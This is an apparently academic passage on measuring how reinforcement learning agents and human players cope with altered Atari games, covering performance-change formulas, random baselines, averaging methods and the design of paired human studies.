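In Kangaroo, the player is a mother who earns points by punching monkeys, collecting fruit and reaching her baby at the top of the level. The altered version removes the monkeys and coconuts, leaving her path to the baby clear. People scored about five times as much as in the original, but none of the six kinds of agent averaged more than 81 points, although three had scored over 13,000 in the original and a fourth close to 10,000. Blüml and colleagues explain that the agents put killing enemies ahead of rescuing the baby. Those enemies had been the agents' main source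 of points.

A 2024 result complicates this explanation. Delfosse and colleagues trained new PPO agents on Kangaroo without dangers for 10 million frames, and these also scored 0. So the altered game is easy for a person but hard for PPO to learn from scratch. A random player scores 0 there too, which suggests that an agent at the start of training rarely or never happens on the moves that earn a first reward. The zeros in the 2025 study show that the trained agents could not climb to the baby in the altered game, but they don't show that training on the original had spoiled an ability PPO would otherwise have had.

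In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, shoots sharks and enemy submarines, and rescues divers. In the version without enemies, people's average score rose from 2,626 to 12,192, and the points must have come from rescues because there was nothing to shoot. The C51 agent's score fell from about 123,600, by far the highest in the original game, to 0. Only two agents, i-DQN and MDQN, still averaged more than 1,000.

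Frostbite is different because the edit leaves the main source of points in place. The player still builds an igloo by jumping from floe to floe, but the floes now line up and stand still. MDQN, the best agent on the original game with 8,349 points, fell to 28, while people went from 1,373 to 7,540. Random play also fell, from 71 to 8, so a player is evidently less likely to land on a still floe by accident, but a person can see where to jump. PPO and IMPALA also collapsed on this version, but they had scored only about 300 on the original, far below the casual players, so they had less skill to lose.

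Blüml and colleagues describe the crossing in Freeway as trivial when the cars are stopped. People doubled their score in this version, from 18 crossings to 36. DQN, C51 and i-DQN had outscored people in traffic, averaging between 27 and 33 crossings, but made none with the cars stopped. MDQN averaged less than one.

But that result depends on where the cars are stopped. The agents also played a second version with stationary cars, which people did not play. Judging by its name, the cars stop at the edge of the road.

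| Agent | Original Freeway | Cars stopped | Cars stopped at the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDQN | 34 | 0.4 | 40 |
| PPO | 31 | 8 | 39 |
| C51 | 32 | 0 | 34 |
| DQN | 27 | 0 | 6 |
| i-DQN | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| IMPALA | 33 | 35 | 11 |

MDQN, PPO and C51 did better on the second version than in the original game, while IMPALA, the only agent to succeed on the first version, lost two thirds of its score. If the study had used the second version instead, MDQN would have looked robust and IMPALA brittle. One variation per game is therefore too few to establish how an agent copes with stationary cars in general, though it does show that the policies depended on details that should hardly matter for crossing the road.

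### Where agents held or gained

IMPALA kept its score on StarGunner, a shooting game, after the mountains in the landscape were removed, and DQN and MDQN lost less than 15%. When the player in Asterix was changed to Obelix, IMPALA's average score rose from 3,543 to 240,218 and C51's from 7,766 to 81,812. Random play also scored about nine times as much as on the original, so points evidently come more easily in this version, but IMPALA, C51 and people all gained by a larger factor. DQN and PPO scored lower than on the original.

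MDQN also improved on Bowling, from 33 to 181, nearly as high as the people's score of 192. On Amidar, i-DQN kept about four fifths of its score, while PPO and IMPALA lost most of theirs.

IMPALA was the least affected of the six. Its average stayed above the professional human reference across a wider set of 32 variations, most of which were not part of the comparison with people. Blüml and colleagues suggest that its smoother updates and its way of collecting experience from many machines may help, and elsewhere they point to its more complex network. The evidence for the network is unclear because they describe PPO's network as the same simple one as DQN's in the main text, but as similar to IMPALA's in the appendix. IMPALA also ran on a different computer with different software. The study did not include an experiment that changed one of these features at a time, which could settle the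 question.

The 15 games are also unrepresentative of altered games, because Blüml and colleagues picked variations on which most agents had lost points and on which they expected people to hold or improve their scores. The proportion of games on which agents failed is partly a result of that choice. PPO's raw score rose on five of the 17 variations that only agents played, but on only one of the 15 that people also played, Bowling, where it still scored less than random play. The selection does not explain the difference between people and agents within a game, because Blüml and colleagues chose the games before they knew how people would do.

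### Two games in which people lost points

People's average score on Ms. Pac-Man fell by about a third, from 997 to 674, when the maze changed. Blüml and colleagues offer two explanations, which their study cannot distinguish. The players may have been tired, since Ms. Pac-Man is a stressful game and most people's scores had already dropped between the practice round and the first scored round. Or they may have learned a safe route through the original maze that was useless in the new one, as the agents seem to have done.

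The agents lost a larger share of their scores than people did. After random-play scores are subtracted, MDQN kept about a third of its score and PPO kept almost none. In absolute terms, however, MDQN still scored 1,412 points in the new maze, about twice what people scored there.

Blüml and colleagues count all 15 variations as simplifications, based on the user study and the design of the changes. But the new maze doesn't meet their own definition, because people who knew the original did worse on it. The agents may have lost some of their score because the maze was harder or because nobody had practised it, but difficulty alone is unlikely to explain a fall from 7,225 to 357.

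It is less clear whether the Bank Heist variation is easier than the original. In the original, police cars appear when the player robs a bank. In the variation, two of the banks become police cars that chase the player constantly, but each robbery earns 50 points. The added police make the game more dangerous, so whether the change helps depends on how well the player can escape. Casual players' average score fell from 269 to 242, but this difference means little because the confidence interval on the variation runs from 72 to 470. All five kinds of agent tested on the variation scored 0, including MDQN and i-DQN, which had averaged about 1,300 in the original.

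### The 2024 pilot and the follow-up

In 2024, Delfosse and colleagues ran a smaller comparison than the 2025 study, testing PPO agents and people on nine variations of eight games and averaging scores over at least three people per game. The agents had trained for only 10 million frames, a twentieth as many as in the 2025 study. The agents' average score fell on all nine variations, while people's rose on eight. The exception was Boxing with one arm disabled, where people went from roughly tying their opponent to losing by about 13 points.

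In the pilot, unlike in the 2025 study, people's average score on Ms. Pac-Man rose when the maze changed, from 4,592 to 6,149. The pilot players were evidently much better at the game than the later group, and their scores varied enormously. The rise is weak evidence because there were so few players, but it is a reason not to conclude from the 2025 results that a new maze generally lowers people's scores.

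In the pilot, Delfosse and colleagues also trained new PPO agents on each variation and tested them on it, a check that the 2025 study did not repeat. On seven of the nine variations, the new agents scored at least 90% of what the original agents had scored on the original game, and on Frostbite with still floes they scored three times as much. PPO could clearly learn these seven variations, and the original agents did worse on them because they had trained on something else. On the other two, Kangaroo without dangers and Donkey Kong without barrels, the new agents also scored nothing, while people did very well.

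A memory edit could in principle disturb a game in ways the experimenter did not intend. The 2026 experiments on rewritten Atari games, described earlier, change the rules in the game's code instead, which reduces this worry. Delfosse and colleagues report that agents trained on the rewritten Kangaroo and Bank Heist picked up the same shortcuts as agents trained on the originals. These experiments are not an independent replication, because largely the same researchers ran them. They also did not have people play the altered games for a score.

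On their project page, Blüml and colleagues list the 2025 study as a preprint (a paper released before formal peer review) and report presenting it at two workshops that year. The 2026 paper on the rewritten games still cites it as a preprint.

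## How should a change in score be measured?

In Pong with the freezing opponent, DQN's average score falls from 19 to −15, while people's average rises from −15.19 to −12.2. The agent loses 34 points and people gain about three, yet they play the altered game at almost the same level. The change in score therefore measures something different from the final score, and its size depends on the formula, the random baseline and the averaging method.

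### From raw differences to performance change

The simplest measure is the raw difference, M_mod − M_orig, where M_orig is a player's average score on the original game and M_mod is the average on the variation. CoinRun's generalisation gap is the same difference with the sign reversed. Raw differences are easy to interpret within one game but hard to compare across games, since 34 points is most of the scoring range in Pong and almost nothing in StarGunner.

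A small gap in score can also come from playing badly everywhere. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that a random policy is likely to have a gap of about 0. In *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* (2023), some agents that practised on levels that a program generated during training also had small gaps, because they did poorly on both the standard training levels and the test levels.

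Dividing the raw difference by the original score gives a relative difference, which puts games on a common scale but depends on the score at which a game starts. DQN's relative difference in Pong is −179%. If Pong gave every player 21 points at the start, the same play would take DQN from 40 to 6, a change of −85%.

Blüml and colleagues avoid this problem by counting from random play. Their *performance change* is

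PC = ((M_mod − R_mod) − (M_orig − R_orig)) / |M_orig − R_orig|

where R_orig and R_mod are the random baselines in the two versions. In Pong, random play averages −20.62 in both. DQN therefore starts 39.62 points above random play and ends 5.62 above it, a loss of 86%. People's margin over random play grows from 5.43 points to 8.42, a gain of 55%. A result of 0 means that the margin has not changed, and −100% means that the player has dropped to the level of random play.

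Another option is to compare the agent with people on the variation itself, using a human-normalised score:

(A − R_mod) / |H_mod − R_mod|

This measures who plays the altered game better only if H_mod comes from people who played that game. In their overview of 32 variations, Blüml and colleagues instead used professional scores from the original games. The professional score in ordinary Freeway is 29.6 crossings, so IMPALA's 35 crossings with the cars stopped give it a score of 1.19, well above the human level of 1. Casual players who faced the same stopped cars averaged 36 crossings, and measured against their average, IMPALA scores 0.98.

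### A smaller loss is not better play

The table covers the four games whose scores the previous section left out. The percentages are calculated from the published averages using the performance-change formula, not quoted from the paper.

| Game and change | Random play | People | DQN | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: the opponent freezes | −20.62 → −20.62 | −15.19 → −12.2 (+55%) | 19 → −15 (−86%) | 9 → 6 (−10%) |
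| Boxing: the player's boxer is red | 1.50 → 1.06 | −2.75 → −0.93 (+53%) | 92 → −2 (−103%) | 94 → −3 (−104%) |
| Breakout: the paddle and ball are red | 1.31 → 1.00 | 8.35 → 10.31 (+32%) | 123 → 4 (−98%) | 303 → 76 (−75%) |
| Space Invaders: the shields move three pixels | 138 → 126 | 238 → 287 (+61%) | 4,173 → 475 (−91%) | 11,514 → 8,252 (−29%) |

In Pong, people improved and IMPALA got slightly worse, but IMPALA still beat the frozen opponent by 6 points, while people lost to it by 12. In Breakout, IMPALA lost three quarters of its margin but still scored seven times as much as people. In Space Invaders, DQN lost 91% but scored 475, compared with 287 for people. All five agents tested on the altered Space Invaders outscored people.

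An agent can also lose a smaller percentage of its score than another agent and still end with fewer points. On Space Invaders, PPO's score fell by 19%, less than IMPALA's, but PPO ended with 1,158 points and IMPALA with 8,252.

In Boxing, the oddest case, people scored below random play in both versions, by 4.25 points in the original and 1.99 in the variation. Their 53% gain means they moved about halfway from their original score to the level of random play. The 95% confidence interval for their altered score runs from −7 to 6, so even this gain is uncertain. PPO fell from 99 to −1, a change of −102%, which left it level with people despite their 53% gain.

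Blüml and colleagues state that performance change does not allow comparisons between players' levels, so these cases are not mistakes by them. The measure is still useful for judging how much an alteration affects a single player. A player should not lose nine tenths of its margin because the shields moved by three pixels. DQN's loss suggests that its policy depended on their exact position, regardless of how many points it still scores.

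The change in score also matters in practice. According to *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, someone about to use a system in a new setting may prefer a smaller gap between training and test scores to a higher test score, because the system is then less likely to perform differently than it did in training. The survey still recommends test performance as the main measure and the gap as a secondary one. That seems right for choosing between systems. The change matters more for finding out whether a policy depended on something the experimenter altered, and the two scores themselves help show how much can be concluded from it.

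### Floors, ceilings and changes in the points available

A *ceiling effect* occurs when a player is so near the maximum score that an improvement barely shows. Pong ends when one side reaches 21, so DQN, at 19, could gain at most two points, or 5% of its margin. People could gain 36 points, or more than 650%. Simplifications make the ceiling effect worse because they give weak players the most room to improve.

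Freeway scores also have a ceiling, because the clock limits the number of crossings. One object-centric agent made 41 with the cars stopped, which is probably close to the maximum. MDQN went from 34 crossings to a nearly perfect 40 when the cars stopped at the edge of the road, a gain of only 17%. People went from 18 to 36 in their version with stationary cars, a gain of 99%.

A *floor effect* is the same problem at the bottom of the scale. People in Pong could lose no more than six points, because they averaged about −15 and the lowest possible score is −21. Because they also scored only slightly above random play, one extra point counts as an 18% change for them, but only 2.5% for DQN. Agents that have reached the floor can't be compared by score. Every agent tested on the altered Bank Heist gets −100%, whether it narrowly missed a bank or drove in circles.

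A variation may also change how many points are available. Subtracting the random baseline corrects for this if every player gains the same number of extra points, but not if each success becomes worth more. If every object in Asterix became worth ten times as much, a player who collected the same objects as before would score 900% more.

The value of points may have changed in the version with Obelix, where the random baseline rises from 219 to 2,063. C51's margin over random play grew by 957%, but people's grew by 1,509%, so C51 fell from 6.6 times the human margin to 4.4 times. The comparison with people is more informative here because they faced the same change in the value of points.

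Seaquest has the opposite problem, because removing the enemies leaves fewer points to win. People averaged 12,192 without enemies, so at least that many points are still available, but nobody has established the maximum. If the maximum were 12,192, MDQN's score would have fallen 33% from its original 18,170 even with perfect play. It actually fell 92%, so MDQN clearly played much worse, but part of the drop may be due to there being fewer points available.

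### When the random baseline is unreliable

Performance change uses a random baseline twice, and an error in either place can distort the result. In ordinary Bowling, Blüml and colleagues measured a random baseline of 63.12, while the published figure they list beside it, from Badia and colleagues, is 23.1.

The lower figure is more believable. Five of the six trained agents scored between 33 and 46 on ordinary Bowling, so if random play earned 63, they were worse than random after 200 million frames of training. In another variation, which only shifts the player to the right, Blüml and colleagues measured a random baseline of 24.25, close to the published figure for the ordinary game.

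If 63.12 is replaced with 23.1 and nothing else changes, people's gain on Bowling falls from 118% to 17% and IMPALA's loss grows from 57% to 230%. People still gain and IMPALA still loses, but the percentages are of very little use.

The problem is worst when a player's original score is close to the baseline, because the formula then divides by a small number. PPO scored 67 on ordinary Bowling, about four points above the higher baseline. Its change is −369% with that baseline and −124% with the lower one, even though its raw score went up.

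For most of the 15 games, the two sets of baselines agree much more closely. In Pong they are −20.62 and −20.7, and in Seaquest they are 70 and 68.4. In Kangaroo the study's figure is 0 and the published one is 52, but the method of averaging may explain the difference.

### How to average, and how far to trust an average

IMPALA's average performance change across the 15 games, calculated from the published scores, is +409%, even though it lost more than half its margin on ten of them. The average is misleading because of one game, Asterix, where the change was more than +7,000%. The median change is −83%.

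*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommends the *interquartile mean*, which averages the middle half of the results, as a compromise between the mean and the median. One extreme game cannot dominate it, as can happen with the mean. It also uses more of the data than the median, which would stay the same even if an agent scored 0 on nearly half the games. For IMPALA's 15 changes, the interquartile mean is about −70%.

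The agents' scores on each game are themselves interquartile means, so a published score of 0 doesn't mean that a player never scored. An agent that scores in only seven of the 30 episodes gets an average of 0, because all seven are in the discarded top quarter. This probably happened with random play in Kangaroo. The study's baseline is 0, but its confidence interval reaches 50, which would be impossible if every episode had scored 0.

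Blüml and colleagues calculated an interquartile mean for each human player and then averaged those means. In 15 minutes, a weak player may get through many short games and a strong player only a few long ones. If one person plays 20 games averaging 100 points and another plays four averaging 1,000, the average over all 24 games is only 250, because most of the games are the weaker player's. Averaging each person's games first gives 550, because both players then count equally.

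One outstanding player can still skew the group average under this procedure, because the last step is an ordinary mean over eight or nine people. Strong players also dominate the percentage change in that average. If one person doubles a score of 100 and another stays at 1,000, the group average rises by only 9%, although the average of their individual changes is 50%. Researchers who want to know how a typical person responds should therefore also calculate each person's change.

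The published confidence intervals come from the *bootstrap*, a method that estimates how much an average might have differed with another sample. For a group of nine people, a computer draws nine names at random, putting each one back before the next draw, so some people may appear more than once and others not at all. It averages the scores of the people drawn and repeats the process thousands of times. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of these averages. When a result combines several games, a *stratified* bootstrap draws separately within each game, so that each game keeps the same share of the sample.

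When the intervals for two scores overlap, as people's did on several games, Agarwal and colleagues recommend calculating an interval for the difference. In a paired study, this means resampling people, keeping each person's two scores together, and calculating the change in each resample. If everyone improved by about the same amount, the interval for the change can be narrow even if the players differ greatly in skill.

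The bootstrap is unreliable when the sample is very small. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that it generally needs more data than other methods to give tight intervals. Agarwal and colleagues trained five methods 100 times each on 26 Atari games, so they could check how often bootstrap intervals from a few runs contained the right answer. The intervals were too narrow with three runs and became reliable at about ten. This is a reason for caution about the 2026 experiments on rewritten Atari games, which used three runs per game.

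Studies should train several agents by each method, however many episodes each agent plays. Thirty episodes from one trained network show how well that network plays, but another network trained by the same method from a different random start may have learned something else. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a result from a single start "an anecdote". The textbook also warns about making many comparisons at once. The 2025 study has 85 pairs of an agent and a game, so about four of 85 correctly computed 95% intervals would miss the true value by chance. These problems matter most for small changes, such as people's two-point gain in Boxing.

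### Allowing for the original score

People and agents usually start with different scores, and a higher score can fall further. Researchers who test image classifiers have a way to allow for this. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of one classifier that gets 80% of the original images right and 75% of a new set, and another that gets 90% and 76%. The second is more accurate on the new images, but its score fell by 14 percentage points, compared with five for the first.

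To decide which is more robust, Taori and colleagues ask how accurate each should have been on the new images, given its original accuracy. They fitted a trend to 78 standard classifiers trained without any special measures for robustness. The trend gives an expected accuracy on the new images, β, for every accuracy on the original ones. The *effective robustness* of a classifier f is the amount by which it beats that expectation:

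ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

A classifier's accuracy is acc₁ on the original images and acc₂ on the new ones. Suppose that standard classifiers with 80% accuracy on the original images usually get 70% on the new ones, and those with 90% usually get 81% (these trend values are invented). The first classifier in the example then has an effective robustness of +5 points, and the second has −5.

A high ρ alone does not make a classifier useful, because a training method can raise ρ while lowering accuracy both with and without the shift. Taori and colleagues therefore add *relative robustness*, a classifier's accuracy under the shift with the special training minus its accuracy under the shift without it. On one test with video frames, classifiers trained to resist deliberately distorted images had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but for a common network design, the training lowered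 accuracy on that test by an average of 8.5 points.

This approach would suit Atari well, but it needs many agents with a wide range of original scores. The published data have at most six agents per game, and they do not follow a clear trend. For example, MDQN scored more than four times as much as PPO on ordinary Space Invaders, but less than PPO after the shields moved. The data also don't include an agent that plays ordinary Pong as badly as the casual players.

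An experimenter could save copies of an agent throughout its training and test them all in the altered environment. Some copies would match people's score in the original environment, and comparing their change in score with people's would remove much of the distortion from floors and ceilings. A half-trained agent may have reached that score by playing very differently from people, but the test is partly meant to detect such differences.

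The choice of variations could still distort the trend. Taori and colleagues tested classifiers on several image collections, one of which consists of photographs that a particular network had misclassified. Classifiers weaker than that network scored close to chance, while stronger ones improved steeply, so a single straight line did not fit. Blüml and colleagues chose variations on which most of their agents had lost points, so a trend fitted to those agents would exaggerate the loss to expect from others.

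### What a study should report

For their rewritten Atari games, Delfosse and colleagues ask researchers to report the score on the original, the score on the variation and the performance change. They also plot both the signed and the absolute change. Signed changes can cancel out, so an agent that doubles its margin on one game and loses all of it on another averages 0%. Its average absolute change is 100%, which measures how sensitive it is but not whether it got better or worse.

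Also reporting the random baseline and the highest attainable score for each version would prevent most of the misreadings described above. In both versions of Pong, the baseline is −20.62 and the maximum is 21, so each score can be written as a percentage of the distance between them. On this scale, DQN falls from 95% to 14%, IMPALA falls from 71% to 64% but scores highest in the altered version, and people improve from 13% to 20%.

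In many games, nobody knows the maximum score. A study can then report the best score that any person or program has reached on that version of the game, including agents trained on it, and label it as a lower limit on the maximum.

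## How should a study that pairs people with agents be designed?

The study's design has to account for differences such as an extra half-hour of practice or a hint on the briefing page, because subtracting a random baseline does not correct for them. Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, list seven ways a game between a person and a program can be unfair: what each side sees, how it acts, how much it has practised, what recorded knowledge it can consult, how much computing power it has, whether it gets tired or nervous, and what it knows about the world outside the game. They conclude that a completely fair contest would require an artificial player that is practically a human being.

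A paired study compares each player's score on the variation with the same player's score on the original, so an advantage distorts the result only if it is worth more points in one version than in the other. In Freeway, for example, slow reactions reduce the number of crossings people make through moving traffic but have almost no effect once the cars stand still. Part of people's gain in that game may therefore come from the removal of a handicap that the agents never had.

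### Practice and tiredness

In the Atari study, every participant played the variation last, so practice may have raised their scores on it and tiredness may have lowered them.

A control group solves most of this. The experimenter picks some participants at random and has them play the original again while the others play the variation. Suppose that people go from 100 points on the original to 150 on the variation, while the control group goes from 100 to 130 by replaying the original. The variation then accounts for

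(150 − 100) − (130 − 100) = 20 points,

and a study without the control group would have credited it with 50. The sign can change too. If people had reached only 120 on the variation, it would have cost them 10 points even though their scores went up.

That matters for the smaller gains in the Atari study. People's average rose by 21% on Space Invaders and 23% on Breakout, so correcting for a practice gain of 30%, as in the invented example, would turn both into losses. The correction would make little difference to Kangaroo, where people scored five times as much. Blüml and colleagues recorded scores during the practice round, and the change between that round and the first scored one gives a rough idea of how fast people were improving. This estimate can't replace a control group, because learning usually slows down.

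Playing the same game a third time may also be duller than trying a new version, and bored players score less. The control group could instead play a version with a change that should not matter. For instance, HackAtari can recolour the display around the playing area in Frostbite.

Another remedy is *counterbalancing*, in which half the participants play the two versions in the opposite order. In *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) recommend it, or at least a random order, for studies that compare people with machine learning systems. With the numbers above, people who play the variation second score 50 points more on it than on the original. People who play it first score 120 on it and then 130 on the original, a difference of −10. Averaging 50 and −10 gives the correct difference, 20.

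This works only if playing the variation first teaches people no more about the original than playing the original first teaches them about the variation. In Kangaroo, it might well teach them more. Someone who learns the route to the baby in the variation, without monkeys, can use it in the original, which would raise their score there and make the variation look less helpful. A control group avoids this problem but requires more people.

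### Learning during the test

Neither method accounts for what people learn about the variation while they play it, so their average over a 15-minute round overstates how well they do without further training.

Unlike a frozen policy, a person keeps learning during the test, so a person's first game on the variation is the closest human equivalent of a zero-shot test. Experimenters can identify that game if the program records the time and score of every game. One game per person is a noisy measure, so this approach needs more participants than averaging over the whole round.

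A study could instead let the agent learn as well. At 60 frames a second, 15 minutes of play is 54,000 frames, or 13,500 decisions for an agent that chooses an action every four frames. The PPO agents in the Atari study updated their networks after every 1,280 decisions, so they would get about ten batches of experience. PPO normally needs far more, so the agent would probably hardly improve. That result would show how slowly PPO learns rather than how the trained policy copes with the change. A study should report the frozen agent beside people's first attempts and the learning agent beside their full 15 minutes.

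The learning agent needs a control copy that spends the same time learning on the original environment. Otherwise a gain could come from additional training in general. Letting the agent continue beyond 15 minutes would also show how much play it needs to get back to its old score.

### What the players are told

Participants in the Atari study signed a consent form that described research on "unknown changes in well-known Atari games", but the sample briefing page, for Freeway, stated the change: "All cars are stopped." The researchers also asked participants to identify the modification, which seems odd if they had already read it, unless the question was an attention check. It is unclear whether the briefing pages for the other 14 games also stated the change, and whether participants still remembered it when they reached the altered round half an hour later.

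A policy that plays from the screen can't receive such a sentence. A person who has read it can decide to walk straight across the road before taking a step, and won't wonder whether the game has crashed. The hint therefore raises people's scores only on the variation, and makes them look better at adapting unaided than they are. The effect is probably small in Freeway or Kangaroo, because anyone can see that the cars have stopped or the monkeys have gone. It could be larger in River Raid, where the fire button works only when there is no way round an obstacle, and an uninformed player might spend a while trying to work out whether the keyboard is faulty.

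The study should tell a random half of the people what has changed and let the other half find out for themselves. The difference in performance between the two halves shows how much the hint helps, and the uninformed half is the proper comparison for the agents. In the consent form, researchers can truthfully tell both halves and the control group that parts of the game may differ between rounds. This warning makes people more alert to changes, but equally so in every group.

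Agents built on language models can read the hint, so a study can give them the same sentence it gives people. However, the written notice on the StressWeb sites helped such agents only a little.

### Novices, experts or people of equal skill

The people in the Atari study had practised far less than the agents. Newcomers have more room to improve and are still learning quickly, so their scores are more likely to rise on the variation. They have also had less time to form habits that the variation could disrupt. Using novices instead of professionals therefore probably favours people in a comparison of score changes.

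| Human reference | What it is good for | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | Finding out whether the variation is easy for ordinary players | They are still learning, and low scores leave room for gains |
| Experts | Comparing players who have all practised for a long time | They are few, and may be talented at games in general |
| People matched to the agent's score | Removing differences due to the starting score | Selection by a lucky score produces an apparent loss |

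Cowley and colleagues say the choice between novices and experts should depend on the study's purpose, but that members of the research team should not be participants. In a study of altered games, novices can show that a variation is not much harder for someone who has the basic idea of the game. Experts are needed to show whether long practice on the original makes any player, human or not, depend on its details.

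Matching people to an agent by score can exaggerate how much a change to the game hurts them, because some high scores are partly luck. Suppose that people average 100 points, the agent scores 200, and the experimenter picks people who also scored 200. If lasting skill accounts for 60% of the variation between people's scores in one round, the group will average only about 160 in the next round (100 + 0.6 × 100), even if the game stays the same. If that round uses the altered game, the change will seem to have caused the 20% drop. The experimenter should therefore select people by their practice scores and measure their score on the original game in a fresh round. The same precaution is needed when half-trained copies of the agent are matched to people.

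A laboratory could also train its own experts by recruiting newcomers at random and paying them to practise one game for 20 hours. At the Atari study's rate of £8.50 an hour, this would cost £170 a person. Random recruitment would avoid selecting for people with a gift for games, and researchers could tell from the players' practice scores when they had stopped improving.

### Screens, buttons and reaction times

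People and agents in the Atari study played the same games, but the PPO agents received small greyscale images. When the paddle and ball in Breakout turn red, a person sees a new colour, while the agent sees a different shade of grey. The change may be more confusing in grey, or barely visible, and this difference affects only the altered version of the game. A study can control for this by showing some of the people the same small greyscale images. If they also miss the ball, the images are causing the problem.

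The agents chose an action every four frames, or 15 times a second. People react more slowly than that. OpenAI's programs for the strategy game Dota 2 had a reaction time of 200 milliseconds, which Canaan and colleagues describe as comparable to a human's in theory. In an Atari game, 200 milliseconds is 12 frames, or three of the agent's decisions.

Canaan and colleagues suggest that randomly repeating a quarter of the agent's actions, as described earlier, also helps to prevent inhuman reaction speeds. It doesn't help much, because even if every repetition lasted a full four frames, the method would delay a new choice by 200 milliseconds or more only 1.6% of the time (0.25³). A fixed delay of 12 frames would match people better, but the agent has to train with it. A delay added only in the test is another distribution shift, which can be severe, as it was for the walking robot with delayed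 commands.

People also faced a delay, because they played in a browser while the game ran on a remote server. Every key press had to travel to the server and every picture had to travel back. A slow connection would do more harm in traffic than among parked cars. An experimenter can measure each participant's delay and exclude those with slow connections before anyone plays. Cowley and colleagues also advise asking participants about their screens and other equipment, since small or blurry images can put some of them at a disadvantage.

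It isn't always sensible to remove such differences. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two StarCraft II professionals while it could observe the whole map at once. Its developers then made it move a camera as a human player does, and it lost a live match to one of the same professionals. The restriction made the contest fairer, but a laboratory that wants to know how its normal agents cope with change should test those agents. It can add a group with a human-like interface to find out whether the interface explains the difference in performance between people and agents.

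### The same test and the same marking

Cowley and colleagues ask for matched trials, in which people and programs face the same test items, or at least items of the same kind and difficulty. In a video game, this includes matching the starting position, the number of lives and the time limit. The time limit is easy to overlook. In the Atari study, people had 15 minutes per round, while agents played 30 episodes. If time runs out while a person is in the middle of a good game, the experimenter has to decide whether to count the unfinished game. Leaving it out lowers the best players' scores, and does so more often in a version without enemies, where games may last longer. Experimenters can avoid this problem by giving both sides the same time limit and counting the points scored by then.

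Research on image recognition offers a precedent for testing trained people on both the original and a new version of a task. Shankar and colleagues (2020) asked trained labellers to classify photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories, and from ImageNetV2, a newer test set modelled on it. The labellers had to learn the categories first because there are so many, including many breeds of dog.

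The hard part was marking the answers, because a photograph may show more than one object. If a photograph of a desk includes a cup, a person who answers "cup" is wrong only because the official label is "desk". *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) cites a study that found more than one valid label in 40–60% of a sample of ImageNet pictures. Single-label marking gives models an advantage over people because models have learned which object the labels tend to name. It would also distort the measured change in accuracy if the new test set contains more ambiguous pictures than the old one. Shankar and colleagues measured human accuracy on 1,000 images and had a panel of five experts review the answers of both people and models.

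Web tasks are harder to mark than games, where the console counts the points. A script that checks for one particular sequence of clicks will fail a person who completes the task another way, so a study of altered websites would do well to use a similar panel.

### How many people?

The Atari study had eight or nine people per game. Researchers usually judge whether a study has enough people by its *power*, the probability that it detects a change of a given size if the change is real. In a paired t-test, the standard test of whether an average change differs from zero, the power to detect a change of a given size depends on the number of people and on the standard deviation of their individual changes, or how much those changes vary from person to person. The table gives the smallest average change that a study detects with 80% power at the customary 5% significance level.

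| People per group | One group, original against variation | Two groups, with a control of equal size |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.16 standard deviations | 1.51 |
| 15 | 0.78 | 1.06 |
| 34 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 64 | 0.36 | 0.50 |

If individual changes have a standard deviation of 40 points, eight people are enough to detect an average change of 46 points but not one of 20. This calculation is based on changes that follow a bell curve. Game scores often don't, so more people may be needed. Adding a control group also increases the number of people needed to detect an effect of half a standard deviation, from 34 to 128.

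A paired study's argument often depends on people not getting worse, but a test that fails to find a drop is weak evidence that there was none. With eight people, a test would miss even a real drop of one standard deviation about a third of the time. The experimenter should decide in advance how large a loss would matter, such as 10% of people's margin over random play, and conclude that people kept their scores only if the confidence interval for their change excludes losses that large or larger.

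Pooling the games helps, but not as much as one might expect. The 128 people in the Atari study are 128 sources of information about human players and only 15 about altered games. A *mixed-effects model* allows for both. For people's scores, put on a common scale, it could be

score = β₀ + β₁ × second + β₂ × altered + p + g + h × altered + ε

"Second" is 1 in the second scored round and 0 in the first, and "altered" is 1 if the player faces the variation and 0 otherwise. β₁ is the gain from practice, and β₂ is the average effect of the variations. The model treats p, g and h as random draws, where p is a person's general skill, g is how high scores run in a game, and h is how far the effect of that game's variation departs from the average. ε is the remaining noise. Without a control group or counterbalancing, "second" and "altered" always have the same value, so no model can separate the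 effect of practice from that of the variation.

The uncertainty in β₂ has two sources. In a simple design where each person plays one game and practice plays no part, its standard error is

√(σₕ² / games + σ² / people)

where σₕ is the standard deviation of h and σ that of individual changes. Take invented values of 0.5 and 1. With 15 games and 128 people the standard error is 0.16. An analysis that ignored the differences between games would arrive at 0.09, and would be too confident. Unlimited participants would only bring it down to 0.13, so a laboratory that wants to draw conclusions about altered games in general should spend its money on more games.

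The same model can include the agents, with each training run taking the place of a person. The study's main result is an extra term that measures how much more the agents lose from the change than people do.

### Exclusions, pay and choices made in advance

Blüml and colleagues excluded a fifth of their participants, some because they had clearly stopped playing. This is reasonable, since the score of someone who has stopped playing doesn't measure how well they can play Freeway. But an agent that stays at the side of the road for a whole episode scores 0, and that score is included in its results. If some people stopped because the altered game baffled them, excluding them makes people look more adaptable than they are.

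An experimenter can reduce this risk by writing down a rule beforehand, such as no key press for 60 seconds, and applying it only to the rounds before the variation. Cowley and colleagues suggest attention checks and some very easy trials with a clear right answer. The study should also report the results with everyone included.

Pay influences effort, and the Atari study was right to base its bonus on scores, because a bonus for improvement would have rewarded people for playing badly at first. During practice the screen also showed a professional's average score. This may have motivated some people and discouraged others in a game like Seaquest, where the professional scored about 16 times as much as the casual players. A laboratory could show everyone the same modest target in every round, or show no target at all.

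Researchers can make many of these decisions in whichever way gives the more striking result. *Preregistration* removes most of that freedom. Before collecting data, the researchers publish a dated plan that states the main measure, the exclusion rules and the number of participants. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for how to report tests of AI systems, likewise calls for a pilot, and for a plan and checks that outsiders can verify before the test runs.

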